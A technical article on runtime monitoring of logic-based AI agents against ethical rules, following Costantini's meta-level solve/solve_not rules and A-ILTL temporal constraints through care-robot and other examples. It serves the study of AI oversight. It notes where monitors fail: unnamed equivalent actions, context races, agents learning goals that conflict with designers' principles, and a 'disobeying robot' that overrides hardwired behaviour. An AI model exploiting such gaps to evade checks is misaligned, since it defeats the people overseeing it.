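# Runtime monitoring of AI agents against ethical principles through meta-level rules

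## Why an agent's ethics would be checked while it runs

Runtime monitoring of an AI agent means checking what the agent does, or is about to do, while it operates, and intervening when its behaviour breaks a rule. Software engineers use the technique to catch faults in running programs. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how artificial systems can behave ethically, use it to check agents against rules that express ethical principles such as privacy. In one family of systems, these rules form a second layer of the agent and refer to its actions, goals and history.

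A care robot on a hospital ward might hold a patient's medication list. If a nurse who is treating the patient asks for the list, the robot should hand it over. If a visitor makes the same request, the robot should refuse unless the patient has agreed. If the nurse asks while the visitor is at the bedside, the robot should probably wait. Whether sharing the list is acceptable depends on who asks, in what role and in what setting, and the robot learns these things only when the request comes.

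Stefania Costantini, a computer scientist at the University of L'Aquila, has worked out the rule-based version of this idea most fully. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) uses the example of an agent facing a criminal to show that what an agent may do depends on context. In a video game, the agent may shoot, except perhaps when small children are watching. In real life, a citizen may shout, call the police or try to defend himself, while a police officer may threaten, arrest and, in extreme cases, shoot.

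### Object level and meta level

An agent's object level carries out its tasks. In the care robot, it answers requests, plans routes and fetches things. The meta level contains statements about the object level. "The nurse is in room 4" is an object-level statement, and "the robot may not share this record now" is a meta-level one. The distinction comes from logic, where a meta-language is used to talk about the sentences of another language. Costantini, Dell'Acqua and Pereira, in *A Multi-Level Time-Committed Framework for Evolving Agents*, point out that much ordinary software already contains meta-level knowledge, but only implicitly in its code. A planning program may treat "near" as symmetric (if A is near B, then B is near A) without containing a rule that says so. Once a programmer writes symmetry down as a rule about relations, the program can apply it to every symmetric relation,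 and other people can read it.

A meta-level rule has to mention an action without carrying it out, so the action needs a name, which logicians call naming or reification. The agent also needs a way to move between the levels. It suspends its task and hands control to the meta level (upward reflection), and control later returns to the task (downward reflection). *A Multi-layer Framework for Evolving and Learning Agents* (Costantini, Dell'Acqua and Pereira) describes two arrangements. Either the meta level runs in parallel and monitors continuously, or the two levels take turns, with control shifting upward periodically or when certain conditions arise. On the ward, a parallel monitor that lags by a second may detect a disclosure only after it has happened. If the robot must pass through the meta level before it shares anything, the check always happens first.

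Most logic-based agent languages follow the BDI model more or less closely. The model describes an agent by its beliefs, desires and intentions, where desires are goals and intentions are the plans the agent has committed to. For example, a robot might believe that a patient has a fever, want the doctor to know, and intend to go to the doctor's office and report it. These distinctions are useful for monitoring because a goal can be objectionable before the agent acts on it, and a meta level with access to the agent's goals can catch it then.

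The rules themselves take the form `Head :- Body`, borrowed from the programming language Prolog. The head holds if everything in the body holds; a comma means "and", and words with a capital letter are variables. An object-level rule for the robot might be

`share(Record, Person) :- asks_for(Person, Record).`

On this rule alone the robot gives any record to anyone who asks. A meta-rule can restrict it:

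`may_execute(share'(Record, Person)) :- about(Record, Patient), treats(Person, Patient).`

Here `share'` is the name of the action `share`, and the rule permits sharing only with someone who treats the patient concerned. Costantini's own notation does this with two special predicates, `solve` and `solve_not`. The word `not` needs some care in such rules because in logic programming it usually means that the agent cannot prove something. A condition like `not objects(Patient)` therefore succeeds even when the patient told a night nurse about an objection and the nurse never entered it in the system.

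Rules about past behaviour also need a trace, the finite record of events and actions so far, for example

`asks_for(visitor, list) 14:02, refuse(visitor) 14:02, share(list, nurse) 14:10.`

Costantini's agents keep this record themselves. Their history contains time-stamped entries for what the agent has perceived, what has arisen in its reasoning and what it has done, and a rule that refers to a past event uses the latest version of that event. The entries reflect the world as the agent perceived it. If the robot mistook the visitor for a nurse, the history shows a disclosure to a nurse, and no rule that relies on the history will detect a violation.

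### Checking before deployment and checking during operation

Developers would rather find a violation before they deploy the robot on the ward, and static verification offers them two formal methods for doing so. A model checker works on a model of the agent, in effect a map of the states it can enter and the steps between them. It searches for a state that breaks a formally stated property, such as "no visitor ever receives a record without consent". A theorem prover starts from a logical formula that describes all possible executions and tries to derive the property from it.

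Model checking and theorem proving are both laborious. In model checking, the number of states can explode as situations combine, and someone usually has to rewrite the agent, at least partly by hand, in the checker's input language. Costantini notes that nothing then guarantees that the rewritten model matches the agent. Theorem proving often needs a person to guide the proof. Still, working tools exist, and static methods extend to ethics. Costantini cites work by Dennis and colleagues that uses model checking to examine agents' ethical choices. Developers can also test the agent in a series of scenarios, though they can hardly identify all the critical ones in advance.

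Runtime verification checks a system's current run against a formal property. It is lightweight because it doesn't require mapping all the system's states, but it can't determine whether runs that haven't happened would satisfy the property. Runtime enforcement also intervenes to prevent or correct violations. Costantini classes her whole approach as runtime verification, although its countermeasures make much of it runtime enforcement as defined here.

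Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in *Specification and Dynamic Verification of Agent Properties*, show how an agent can use the same rule either to prevent a violation or to repair one. Their rule is that an agent must never drop a goal that it has not yet achieved and whose deadline has not passed. The agent can check the rule before dropping a goal, and keep the goal if the rule forbids dropping it. Or it can check its behaviour afterwards and repair the damage, in their example by raising its level of commitment to its goals. Repair is good enough for a dropped goal, because the agent can take it up again. But an agent has to check before it discloses information or does anything else that cannot be undone. The care robot, for example, cannot take back a medication list that a visitor has read.

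### Why checking beforehand is not enough

Costantini's case against relying on static verification alone rests on three features of agents.

The first reason is that an agent can learn, and a proof about a robot does not cover rules it learns later. Costantini and colleagues considered repeating the verification after each change. They argue that developers would have to do this a huge number of times, at a cost each time, and that a full check would still have to cover scenarios nobody knows in advance. The strength of the first objection depends on how often the agent changes. Developers could run a model checker after every change to a robot that is updated once a quarter, but not to one that adjusts its behaviour after every conversation.

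Agents also form new goals. Costantini draws on Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), which warns that an agent constantly interacting with its environment may learn things, and form objectives from them, that conflict with the principles its designer thought were built in. Suppose the care robot learns that visitors are calmer when they know more, and makes calm visitors a goal. Nobody would have proved anything about this goal beforehand, because nobody specified it. Costantini therefore wants agents to report new objectives to their users.

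Her third reason is that many systems are open, so agents from other makers can join and leave while the system runs. When the hospital connects a pharmacy's ordering agent to the ward network, the care robot starts receiving requests that no earlier model included. This problem seems the hardest of the three to solve with more work beforehand, because the agents to be modelled may not exist yet.

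Even without learning or newcomers, the order in which events arrive can defeat a static check. Costantini (2012), in *Self-checking Logical Agents*, argues that the set of possible events is often so large that computing every combination is infeasible, which makes static techniques "only partially applicable". Her example is a self-driving car that must respect speed limits. Because temporary limits and emergencies are unpredictable, she considers a combination of static and runtime checks more practical, though she concedes that checking in advance might seem sufficient in this case.

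Costantini presents runtime checking as a complement to static verification. With the care robot, for example, a developer could try to prove before deployment that the rule layer never permits disclosure without the patient's consent to a person it has classified as a visitor. Only the running system can establish whether the person at the bedside is a visitor and whether the patient consented this morning. Costantini identifies the boundary between properties that can be verified in advance and those that must be checked at runtime as an open problem. She would like to verify more properties statically, because runtime checks can slow an agent down.

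Even a model checker that searches every state of its model looks only for violations of the properties that a designer wrote down, and a runtime monitor has the same limit. If the robot learns to reassure visitors by telling them which ward the patient is *not* on, a rule about the action `share` will not stop it. The arguments from learning and new goals therefore show that static checks leave a gap, but not how much of it a given set of runtime rules will fill.

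### What kind of ethical agent this makes

Machine ethics, which took shape in the early 2000s, distinguishes between implicitly and explicitly ethical agents. Designers build an implicitly ethical agent to avoid unethical outcomes, while an explicitly ethical agent can itself reason about ethics. Costantini describes her rule-monitoring approach as implicit, and as explicit "only to some extent".

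The other distinction, which Costantini takes from Allen and colleagues, is about where the ethics comes from. In a top-down approach, the designer constrains the machine with predefined rules or norms. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns to recognise morally difficult situations and respond to them correctly. A hybrid approach combines the two.

A rule monitor is top-down in form because it holds behaviour to explicit rules, but the content of those rules can be learned. In Costantini's scheme, the designer supplies the test of what counts as ethical, and may write it by hand, have the system learn it from annotated cases, or combine the two, which makes the whole a hybrid. She calls the approach "agnostic" about the ethical reasoning behind the rules. In this respect it resembles the ethical governor that Ronald Arkin proposed to restrain robots' behaviour at runtime.

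Costantini suggests that the meta level could also block behaviour that the designer hardwired, if a rule the agent has since learned marks that behaviour as wrong in the present context. She describes such an agent as a potentially "disobeying robot". For example, a robot hardwired to answer all staff requests might refuse a porter who asks for a psychiatric history. This use brings the approach closest to explicit ethics, but it depends on trusting what the agent has learned, and Costantini calls the results of learning unpredictable and potentially unreliable.

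Explicit rules also help an agent explain its decisions. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) argue in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* that trust in an agent requires such explanations as well as verified ethical behaviour. When a meta-rule blocks an action, the failed condition can serve as the explanation. For example, the robot refused because the person does not treat the patient.

### How the idea developed

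Meta-level monitoring was developed before it was applied to ethics. In 2008 Costantini and colleagues described a meta level that supervises a base level, checks that it does its tasks correctly and on time, and adds or removes pieces of its program when something goes wrong. They were interested in agents that learn, partly by imitating other agents, and that must judge whether what they have learned is any good. In a brief remark in the *Multi-Level* chapter, Costantini and colleagues suggest that agents might do better with updatable moral principles at the meta level, and that self-checking could ensure that agents respect them.

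*Self-checking Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2013) proposes checks intended to make agents less brittle, meaning less likely to fail in circumstances their designers did not consider. It is a two-page summary of the 2012 workshop paper of the same title, and its examples are a person on a diet and a car under guarantee. The checks use A-ILTL, a logic for stating what must hold over an interval of time, and an agent that finds a violation tries to repair itself. *Runtime Self-Checking via Temporal (Meta-)Axioms for Assurance of Logical Agent Systems* (Costantini and De Gasperis, 2014) presents such constraints as a way to provide assurance, meaning grounds for users to rely on a system.

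Costantini, De Gasperis and colleagues (2018) brought machine ethics into this work with *Trustworthiness and Safety for Intelligent Ethical Logical Agents via Interval Temporal Logic*. They argued that putting machine ethics into practice involves trustworthiness and safety: an agent should do what people expect of it, at least for its high-priority goals even when something malfunctions, and should not behave in unexpected and potentially harmful ways. On that view, the existing self-checks were already tools for ethics. The journal version of *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour* (Costantini, 2022, *Journal of Logic and Computation*) combines meta-rules for single actions with the constraints over time. It still applies the same toolkit to office heating, a robot's battery and a service queue, as well as to ethical cases.

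## Rules that permit or block a single action

Costantini's meta-rules for single actions take effect when an agent attempts something. She designed them for reactive behaviour, meaning an agent's immediate response to an event. A designer writes the rules with two special predicates. `solve` specifies when the agent may carry out an action or pursue a goal, and `solve_not` specifies when it may not.

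Costantini offers a sample of each. With the variables spelled out, the permitting rule is

`solve(execute_action'(Action')) :- present_context(Context), agent_role(Role), allowed(Context, Role, Action'), ethical(Context, Role, Action').`

It lets the agent execute an action if the action is both allowed and ethical, given the agent's present context and role. The blocking rule is

`solve_not(execute_action'(Action')) :- present_context(Context), ethical_exception(Context, Action').`

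This rule stops any action that counts as an ethical exception in the present context. The context and the role are facts in the agent's knowledge base, so the rule can permit an action at one moment and block it at the next. The designer supplies the test for `ethical`. In Costantini's example of the criminal, `allowed` would distinguish the police officer from the citizen. `Role` is the agent's own role. The sample rules do not represent the requester's role separately, so a care robot would need that information in the context or in the description of the action.

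### Naming the action

The apostrophes in these rules mark names. Costantini explains naming with the atom `p(a,b,c)`, a basic statement that the relation `p` holds between `a`, `b` and `c`. First-order logic, on which Prolog-style rules rest, has variables for objects such as `a` but not for relations, and it does not allow one atom to be an argument of another. A designer who stays within first-order logic therefore cannot write `ethical(p(a,b,c))` if `p` is a predicate, or write one rule that covers every predicate.

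Naming avoids this problem by adding new constants. The constant `p'` stands for the predicate `p`, and `a'`, `b'` and `c'` stand for `a`, `b` and `c`. The designer can combine these into a full name for the atom `p(a, b, c)`, such as `atom(pred(p'), args([a', b', c']))`, which Costantini shortens to `p'(a', b', c')`. In the logic, the name is an object, so it can be used as an argument, and a metavariable such as `Action'` can range over names. Costantini writes `↑A` for the name of any atom `A`.

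In *Reflection and Introspection for Humanized Intelligent Agents*, Costantini, Dyoub and Pitoni do not allow ordinary variables to stand for names, or `solve` and `solve_not` to take themselves or each other as arguments. The agent therefore has no further level that permits or blocks its own meta-rules. Some earlier designs allowed more levels. In Smith's 1984 work on the programming language LISP, a program could name the whole state of its interpreter, start another interpreter to inspect that state, and repeat this any number of times. Costantini and colleagues name only the parts of the agent's state that a check needs, because a record of the entire state is too low-level to reason with easily.

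Naming may not be necessary. *In Praise of Impredicativity* (2018) presents Reflective Predicate Logic, in which formulas can appear where first-order logic expects terms, as they already do in Prolog programs that manipulate other programs. The logic is a conservative extension of first-order logic, so it does not change what follows from ordinary first-order statements, and the article describes it as considerably simpler than approaches based on reification. If that is right, naming is needed only within first-order logic, and an agent could check itself without it. In any case, Costantini's semantics does not depend on which naming scheme the designer picks.

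### From attempt to execution

Maes, in *Computational reflection*, defined reflection as what a computational system does when it reasons about itself and possibly affects itself by doing so. In Costantini's design the attempt at an action sets this off. Suppose a nurse who treats the patient asks the care robot for the medication list, and nobody else is in the room. The robot's knowledge base contains

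`present_context(private). agent_role(care_robot).`

Suppose also that the designer has classed sharing the list with a treating nurse as allowed and ethical for a care robot in every context, with one exception:

`ethical_exception(visitor_present, share'(list', nurse')).`

The request then goes through these steps:

1. The object level reaches the subgoal `execute_action(share(list, nurse))`. A subgoal is one of the conditions or actions in the body of a rule.
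2. The interpreter, the program that runs the agent's rules, suspends the subgoal and builds its name, `execute_action'(share'(list', nurse'))`.
3. The interpreter looks for meta-rules whose heads match this name. Both sample rules match, because `Action'` can stand for any action, and control moves to the meta level (upward reflection).
4. The interpreter evaluates the `solve` rule. The context is `private`, the role is `care_robot`, and the action is both allowed and ethical, so `solve` succeeds.
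5. The interpreter evaluates the `solve_not` rule. It finds no exception for the context `private`, so `solve_not` fails.
6. Control returns to the object level (downward reflection), and the robot gives the nurse the list.

Now suppose the nurse asks while a visitor is sitting at the bedside, and the knowledge base contains `present_context(visitor_present)` instead. `solve` succeeds as before, since the designer classed the action as ethical in every context. But this time the interpreter finds the exception, `solve_not` succeeds as well, and the robot does not share the list. An action `A` runs only if three conditions hold together:

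- the object level calls for `A`;
- `solve(↑A)` succeeds, or no `solve` rule applies to `A`;
- `solve_not(↑A)` does not succeed.

In the *Humanized* paper, Costantini and colleagues correctly state that an action is cancelled if an applicable `solve` rule fails or an applicable `solve_not` rule succeeds. Costantini's 2024 text instead attributes cancellation to the "failure" of a `solve_not` rule, apparently by mistake, since the same page states that the action goes ahead only if `solve_not` does not succeed.

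What the agent does after a cancellation is less clear. In both papers, control passes to the next subgoal. In ordinary Prolog, when a subgoal fails, the interpreter abandons the rest of the rule and goes back to look for another way to reach the goal. The difference would matter if the robot's rule were "share the list, then record that the nurse has been informed". Under ordinary Prolog the robot would record nothing, but if control moved on, it would record a disclosure that never took place, and later checks on its history would rely on a false entry. The meta-rule also doesn't supply an alternative to the cancelled action, so if the robot is to suggest meeting the nurse in the corridor, the designer has to program that separately.

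A successful `solve_not` always overrides `solve`, so a `solve_not` rule can make an exception to a `solve` rule, but not the other way round. Costantini notes, for example, that an ambulance may exceed the speed limit in an emergency. If the designer blocks speeding with a `solve_not` rule, no `solve` rule for ambulances can lift the block. The designer has to add the emergency to the blocking rule as a condition that makes it fail. This is easy enough with a few exceptions, but each new one requires editing an existing prohibition.

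Costantini suggests that the proof procedure of languages based on resolution, such as Prolog and her group's agent language DALI, could be extended to call the meta-rules automatically. (Resolution proves a goal by finding a rule whose head matches it and then proving the rule's body.) She leaves the details to whoever adapts a particular language. An implementer must run the check before the action has any effect. If `execute_action` succeeded before the interpreter called `solve_not`, the interpreter could still mark the action as failed, but the visitor would already have heard the list.

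### Whether the semantics matches the procedure

Besides the procedure, Costantini gives a declarative semantics, which fixes what a program means without describing how an interpreter runs it. She starts from whatever semantics the host language already has and treats it as a function from a program to sets of atoms. Each set is a list of statements that are true together. The candidate atoms come from the program's own vocabulary: one takes its rules and replaces the variables with constants in every possible way. Metavariables take only names of the right kind, so a metavariable in the position of a predicate takes the name of a predicate. Costantini then keeps only the acceptable sets, which satisfy two schemata for every atom `A`:

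`A ← solve(↑A)`

`¬A ← solve_not(↑A)`

In an acceptable set, `A` must be true if the set contains `solve(↑A)` and false if it contains `solve_not(↑A)`. An advantage of this approach is that the host language's semantics does not have to change. Once the acceptable sets are determined, one can delete the `solve` and `solve_not` atoms, leaving only a description of the object level.

The schemata do not describe the procedure, though, because the procedure makes the success of an applicable `solve` rule necessary for the action, while the schema makes it sufficient. Suppose a visitor asks for the list and the robot's object level would give it to anyone who asks. `solve` fails because sharing with a visitor is not ethical, so the procedure blocks the disclosure. But the schema `A ← solve(↑A)` has no consequences when `solve` is false. Unless a `solve_not` rule covers the case, a set of atoms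 in which the robot gives the visitor the list is still acceptable.

In the reverse case, nobody has asked for anything, but sharing the list with the treating nurse is still allowed and ethical. `solve` therefore holds, and the schema makes it true that the robot shares the list, even though sharing it was only permitted.

In the case of the visitor at the bedside, both meta-rules succeed. The procedure blocks the action, but the schemata require both `A` and `¬A`, which no consistent set can satisfy. A conflict over one action therefore leaves the whole program with no acceptable set, and so without a meaning.

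For the full semantics, Costantini refers to her earlier work with Lanzarone and with Formisano, some of which explains where the `solve` schema comes from. Costantini (1994), in *A metalogic programming approach*, describes Reflective Prolog, a language whose truth predicate connects names with what they name and so extends the meaning of ordinary predicates. It was designed to let a program derive more than its object-level rules alone would yield. The language had a working interpreter, and its extended resolution was proved sound and complete for definite programs, which contain no negation. That result does not settle what should happen when `solve` and `solve_not` conflict.

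*Augmenting Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Languages with Customizable Metalogic Features* (Costantini and Formisano, 2019) uses the same two schemata for properties of relations. If a program contains `friend(george, ann)` and declares friendship symmetric, a `solve` rule lets it derive `friend(ann, george)`. A sufficient condition is right here because the aim is to add true statements. A `solve_not` rule removes statements, such as the statement that someone is their own friend when the designer has declared friendship irreflexive. *Adding Metalogic Features to Knowledge Representation Languages* (Costantini and Formisano, 2021) extends this work to Datalog±, a family of rule languages for reasoning over data, but still addresses properties of relations rather than control of an agent's actions.

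The 2019 paper does repair the conflict between the two predicates. In its procedure for resolution, the interpreter first looks for a proof of a goal and then tries `solve_not`, whose success forces the goal to fail. This order is harmless for deriving friendships, though for physical actions it raises the timing problem described above. The paper also has a translation into Answer Set Programming, in which a solver computes the sets of atoms that fit a program's rules. For each predicate `p` that the meta-rules name, the translation adds

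`p(X1,...,Xn) :- solve(p', X1,...,Xn), not solve_not(p', X1,...,Xn).`

and attaches the same `not solve_not` condition to the existing rules for `p`. If `solve` and `solve_not` both succeed, `p` simply isn't derived, and no contradiction arises.

But this translation still doesn't require `solve` to succeed before `p` can be derived. It adds the condition `not solve_not` to the existing rules for `p`, and another rule derives `solve` from `p`, so any object-level conclusion counts as solved unless `solve_not` prevents it. The translation also copies facts (rules without conditions) unchanged. If a programmer has entered `friend(george, george)` as a fact, it stays in the result even though friendship is irreflexive. This appears to contradict the paper's theorem, given with a proof sketch, that the translated program yields only acceptable sets. An agent's designer would at least have to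 avoid writing anything that needs blocking as a fact.

A better fit for permissions comes from the *Humanized* paper, where Costantini and colleagues use a different pair of schemata:

`¬A ← ¬solve(↑A)`

`¬A ← solve_not(↑A)`

Under these schemata, `solve` is necessary for an action but never forces it, and an action is blocked when both predicates succeed. However, the schemata apply to every atom, including those without a `solve` rule. For such an atom, `solve(↑A)` cannot be derived, so `A` is false if underivable statements count as false, as they usually do in logic programming. Read literally, the schemata would block every action without a `solve` rule and rule out ordinary beliefs, such as the nurse being in room 4. The paper's own procedure allows these actions and beliefs.

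| Case | Procedure | Costantini's 2024 schemata | Schemata of Costantini and colleagues | Translation by Costantini and Formisano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempts `A`; no meta-rule applies | `A` runs | `A` can hold | `A` is false | `A` holds |
| The agent attempts `A`; `solve` fails, no `solve_not` | `A` is blocked | `A` can hold | `A` is false | `A` holds |
| The agent attempts `A`; both succeed | `A` is blocked | contradiction | `A` is false | `A` is false |
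| `solve` succeeds, no `solve_not`; the agent never attempts `A` | nothing happens | `A` must hold | `A` need not hold | `A` holds |

None of the three matches the procedure in every case. The repair looks small. It would keep the schemata of Costantini and colleagues but apply `¬A ← ¬solve(↑A)` only to atoms that have an applicable `solve` rule. Without this change, a programmer can still build the procedure and it will block what it should, but a proof about acceptable sets would not automatically hold for the agent that runs on the ward. That weakens one of the main reasons for using a logic-based agent, which is that people can prove things about it.

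### What gets past the check

An action to which no meta-rule applies runs unchecked. How often this happens depends on how general the designer makes the rules. Costantini's sample `solve` rule matches anything that passes through `execute_action`, so an agent with this rule may do only what it can show to be allowed and ethical. The care robot could not open a door until someone had classified that action. If the designer writes only the sample `solve_not` rule, the robot may do anything that is not on the list of exceptions. This choice matters a great deal for agents that learn new behaviour, which are a large part of the case for runtime checks. Such an agent cannot use a newly learned action under the general `solve` rule until the action is classified, whereas under `solve_not` alone it can use the action until someone notices a problem.

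The two kinds of rule also respond differently to missing information. If the robot cannot establish its role, the sample `solve` rule fails and the action does not run. If it does not detect the visitor, the `solve_not` rule finds no exception and the action goes ahead. Contradictory information has the opposite effect. If the robot adds `visitor_present` to its knowledge base when the visitor arrives but does not delete `private`, a Prolog interpreter tries both contexts. The `solve` rule then succeeds if the action is ethical in either context, while the `solve_not` rule blocks the action if either contains an exception. A careful designer would therefore want both kinds of rule for an action that could cause serious harm, so that neither a gap in the robot's knowledge nor a stale entry could alone allow the action.

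The context can also change while the check is running. Costantini and colleagues recommend confirming at the end of a check that the context is still the same. For example, a visitor might walk in after the interpreter has read `private` but before the care robot starts speaking. Rechecking the context shortens this gap, but a visitor could still come in while the robot is reading a long medication list aloud.

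A more basic limitation is that the interpreter recognises an action only by its name. The designer may have blocked `share'(list', visitor')` but forgotten that the robot can also `display` the list on its screen. The nurse and the visitor would see these as much the same act, but `display'` and `share'` are different constants, so a rule about one does not apply to the other. The rules also have no effect on an action that the object level calls directly, without going through `execute_action`.

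The work on properties of relations suggests a partial remedy. Costantini and Formisano have a meta-rule by which a program can derive statements about one relation from statements about another that the designer has declared equivalent. In their example `friend` and its Italian translation `amico` share everything derived about either. A designer could write a similar rule for prohibitions:

`solve_not(execute_action'(P'(X', Y'))) :- equivalent(P', R'), solve_not(execute_action'(R'(X', Y'))).`

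If the program contains `equivalent(display', share')`, a `solve_not` rule that stops the robot from sharing a record with someone would also stop it from displaying the record to that person, provided that the robot displays records through `execute_action`. Someone still has to think of the equivalence, and many ways of giving away information are not always equivalent to `share`. For example, turning the screen towards the door is usually harmless.

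Costantini calls these meta-rules "punctual" because each applies to one action at one point in time. The robot might tell a visitor which ward a patient is on and later mention what that ward treats. Each answer could pass its check, even though the two together reveal the diagnosis.

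## Constraints on behaviour over time

A meta-rule checks an action once, when the agent attempts it. If the care robot shows a nurse a patient's medication list on its screen while nobody else is in the room, the action passes the check. A visitor who walks in three minutes later can read the list, but no meta-rule applies because the robot hasn't attempted anything new. To notice the problem, the robot would have to check a condition that covers a period of time, such as "the list is never on the screen while a visitor is present".

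Costantini writes such conditions in A-ILTL (Agent-Oriented Interval Linear Temporal Logic). Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a standard logic for describing what holds along a sequence of states, and A-ILTL adds operators that apply to only part of the sequence.

### Eventually, always and never

The robot's visit to the patient might leave this trace:

| State | Time | Event | `on_screen` | `visitor_present` |
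|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14:00 | The robot enters the room | false | false |
| 1 | 14:02 | The nurse asks for the list | false | false |
| 2 | 14:03 | The robot displays the list | true | false |
| 3 | 14:06 | A visitor comes in | true | true |
| 4 | 14:07 | The robot clears the screen | false | true |
| 5 | 14:15 | The visitor leaves | false | false |

In the definitions below, φ is a statement in the agent's own language, `m` and `n` are the first and last states of the interval, and `M, j ⊨ φ` means that φ is true in state `j` of the sequence `M`.

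- **Eventually:** `M, i ⊨ F(m,n) φ` if `M, j ⊨ φ` for at least one `j` with `m ≤ j ≤ n`. On this trace `F(1,4) on_screen` is true because of state 2.
- **Always:** `M, i ⊨ G(m,n) φ` if `M, j ⊨ φ` for every `j` with `m ≤ j ≤ n`. `G(2,3) on_screen` is true, but `G(2,4) on_screen` is false because the screen is clear in state 4.
- **Never:** `M, i ⊨ N(m,n) φ` if there is no `j` with `m ≤ j ≤ n` and `M, j ⊨ φ`. `N(0,5) (on_screen ∧ visitor_present)` is the privacy condition, and state 3 makes it false.

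"Never φ" means the same as "always not φ", so the third operator is only a convenience. The current state `i` does not appear on the right-hand side of any definition, so `m` and `n` are fixed positions in the sequence, not distances from the present.

A robot in state 2 cannot yet observe states 3 to 5. In her 2012 paper on self-checking agents, Costantini therefore has the agent treat a constraint as satisfied before its interval begins, answer provisionally during the interval, and give a final answer at the interval's last state, which she calls the crucial state. A single violation, like the one in state 3 here, settles an "always" or "never" constraint early. An "eventually" constraint can be known to have failed only once the interval has ended, and a finite trace can never settle some constraints that have no end.

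A state is a stage in the agent's evolution. It consists of the agent's history, its program at that stage, and the program's meaning (roughly, the statements that follow from the program). A new state begins when an internal or external event affects the agent, rather than at fixed intervals, which is why the trace jumps from 14:07 to 14:15. Under the 2012 definitions, a constraint that starts at 14:10 would first apply in the 14:15 state.

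Because the program is part of the state, it can change from one state to the next. The robot may learn a rule between states 3 and 4, and the same constraint still applies. A designer therefore doesn't need to know what the program will become, only which statements should or should not follow from it.

Designers cannot put one temporal operator inside another. This excludes the natural form of many obligations, such as "always, if a visitor comes in, the screen is eventually clear within a minute". The forerunner of A-ILTL allowed such formulas. Costantini, Dell'Acqua and colleagues use one in *Runtime Verification of Agent Properties* to require that an agent always acknowledge a request within five time units. By 2012 Costantini allowed an interval operator inside an ordinary LTL operator but not inside another interval operator, and her 2024 text excludes nesting altogether. The 2012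 paper restricts nesting because the logic would otherwise have to represent intervals and how they interact, whereas the simple version is no more complex than LTL.

### Rules that react to a violation

A constraint becomes useful at runtime when it comes with a reaction. Costantini's reactive rules have the form

`OP(M,N;K) φ :: χ ÷ ρ`

`OP` is an operator, written as `EVENTUALLY`, `ALWAYS` or `NEVER` in DALI, her group's language. `M` and `N` bound the interval, and `K` is the checking period. φ is the condition to check. χ is the context, a query that fills in the variables before the check. ρ is the reaction, which the agent carries out when it finds that the monitoring condition (everything to the left of `÷`) does not hold.

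Costantini's example is a controller that keeps an office between 19 and 21 degrees during working hours:

```
ALWAYS(8:00, 17:00; 10m)  19 ≤ temperature_N ≤ 21
  ÷ modify_temperature_A(S),
    S IN {external_electricity, gas, solar_panel_electricity : less_expensive}
```

The suffix `N` marks a present observation and `A` an action. There is no context because the condition contains no variables to fill in. If the controller reads 18.4 degrees at 8:00, the condition fails, and the controller heats the office with whichever energy source is cheapest at that hour. If it reads 19.3 degrees at 8:10, it does nothing. At 13:00 it might read 21.6 degrees and react again, using electricity from the solar panels, which are now the cheapest source. A reaction can have several parts, each with its own precondition, and the agent skips any part whose precondition fails.

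The two papers differ on when the agent reacts to a violation. In Costantini's 2012 paper, the repair follows the crucial state. In the office example, that would be after 5 p.m., when the heating is no longer useful. The 2024 definition corrects this by letting the agent react within the interval. But if an implementer applied it naively to `EVENTUALLY`, the agent would react at the first check where the event had not yet happened. A sensible implementation reacts to the first bad state for `ALWAYS` and `NEVER`, but waits for the deadline for `EVENTUALLY`.

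The 2012 paper also allows an optional second action when the constraint succeeds. For example, a dieter who has not lost five kilograms by 10 June starts a stricter diet, while one who has lost them returns to normal eating.

The context often makes nesting unnecessary, because it can take the start of the interval from an event in the agent's history. In the 2012 paper an agent runs a cash machine in a room with a door sensor, and calls an operator if a customer has not left after five minutes:

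```
EVENTUALLY(T, T1; 30s)  exit_customer_P : T2
  :: enter_customer_P : T,  T1 = T + 5m,  T2 > T,  T2 ≤ T1
  ÷ alert_operator_A
```

The suffix `P` marks a past event, and `T` is the time the customer came in. The rule has the effect of "always, if a customer enters, the customer eventually leaves within five minutes", without nesting one operator inside another. But a reference to a past event picks out only its latest occurrence. If a second customer enters after four minutes, `T` moves to the new time, and the agent stops timing the first customer, who may have collapsed. When the second customer leaves, the rule is satisfied for both. To prevent this, the designer would have to record who entered and left, with a separate entry for each person.

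### Conditions that depend on what happens next

Some requirements begin with an event and remain reasonable only as long as nothing exceptional happens. For these Costantini introduces evolutionary expressions. One of her examples concerns a mobile robot's battery, and it can be built up in five steps:

1. **The trigger.** `recharge_battery_P : T` refers to a past event, the last recharge, at time `T`. A trigger can also be a sequence of events, and the agent starts checking when the first of them has happened.
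2. **The property.** `ALWAYS(T, T + 6 hours) charge_level(L), L > low` requires the charge to stay above a low level for six hours.
3. **Expected events.** `::: normal_usage_action(Act)*` lists what may happen without affecting the requirement, such as moving around or delivering packages. The asterisk stands for any number of occurrences, including none.
4. **Breaking events.** `:::: extensive_usage_action(Act)*` lists what voids the requirement. If a pipe bursts and the robot spends hours drying the floor, nobody should expect the battery to last.
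5. **Countermeasures.** `÷ stop_robot_operation | alert_user_possible_fault_A || recharge_battery_G` specifies what to do. The robot first stops. After a violation it alerts the user (the action behind the single bar), and after a breaking event it adopts the goal of recharging (behind the double bar).

The last step depends on a distinction between violated and broken expressions. An expression is violated if the property fails without any breaking event. It is broken if a breaking event has occurred, after which the property no longer has to hold. For example, a low battery after ordinary deliveries suggests a fault in the battery or the charging station, which a person should look at, whereas after a flood it only means that the robot needs charging.

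Costantini's 2012 definition of "broken" is narrower than her 2024 definition because it also requires the property to have failed. If the robot has spent ten minutes drying a floor and its battery is still nearly full, the expression is broken under the 2024 definition and the robot goes to recharge, whereas under the 2012 definition it carries on working. Costantini's description of the battery example, in which the robot recharges when the battery is low after exceptional use, fits the 2012 definition.

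The wider definition better suits another of her examples, a cash-machine agent that expects the machine not to run low for eight hours after a refill. The agent treats a robbery as a breaking event, whose countermeasure is to call the police. If the robber leaves enough money that the machine does not run low, the agent calls the police under the 2024 definition but not under the 2012 one, so a designer has to know which definition the interpreter follows.

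Breaking events can also disable a constraint by accident. The formal definition tests only whether the agent's history contains a breaking event, not whether that event came after the trigger. Under a literal reading, a flood in March that is still in the history in April would void the constraint after every later recharge, and the robot would never report a faulty battery. To prevent this, the designer would have to delete old events or compare their times with `T`. The problem could be serious for an ethical constraint. If an emergency suspends a privacy rule, someone has to make sure that the rule applies again afterwards.

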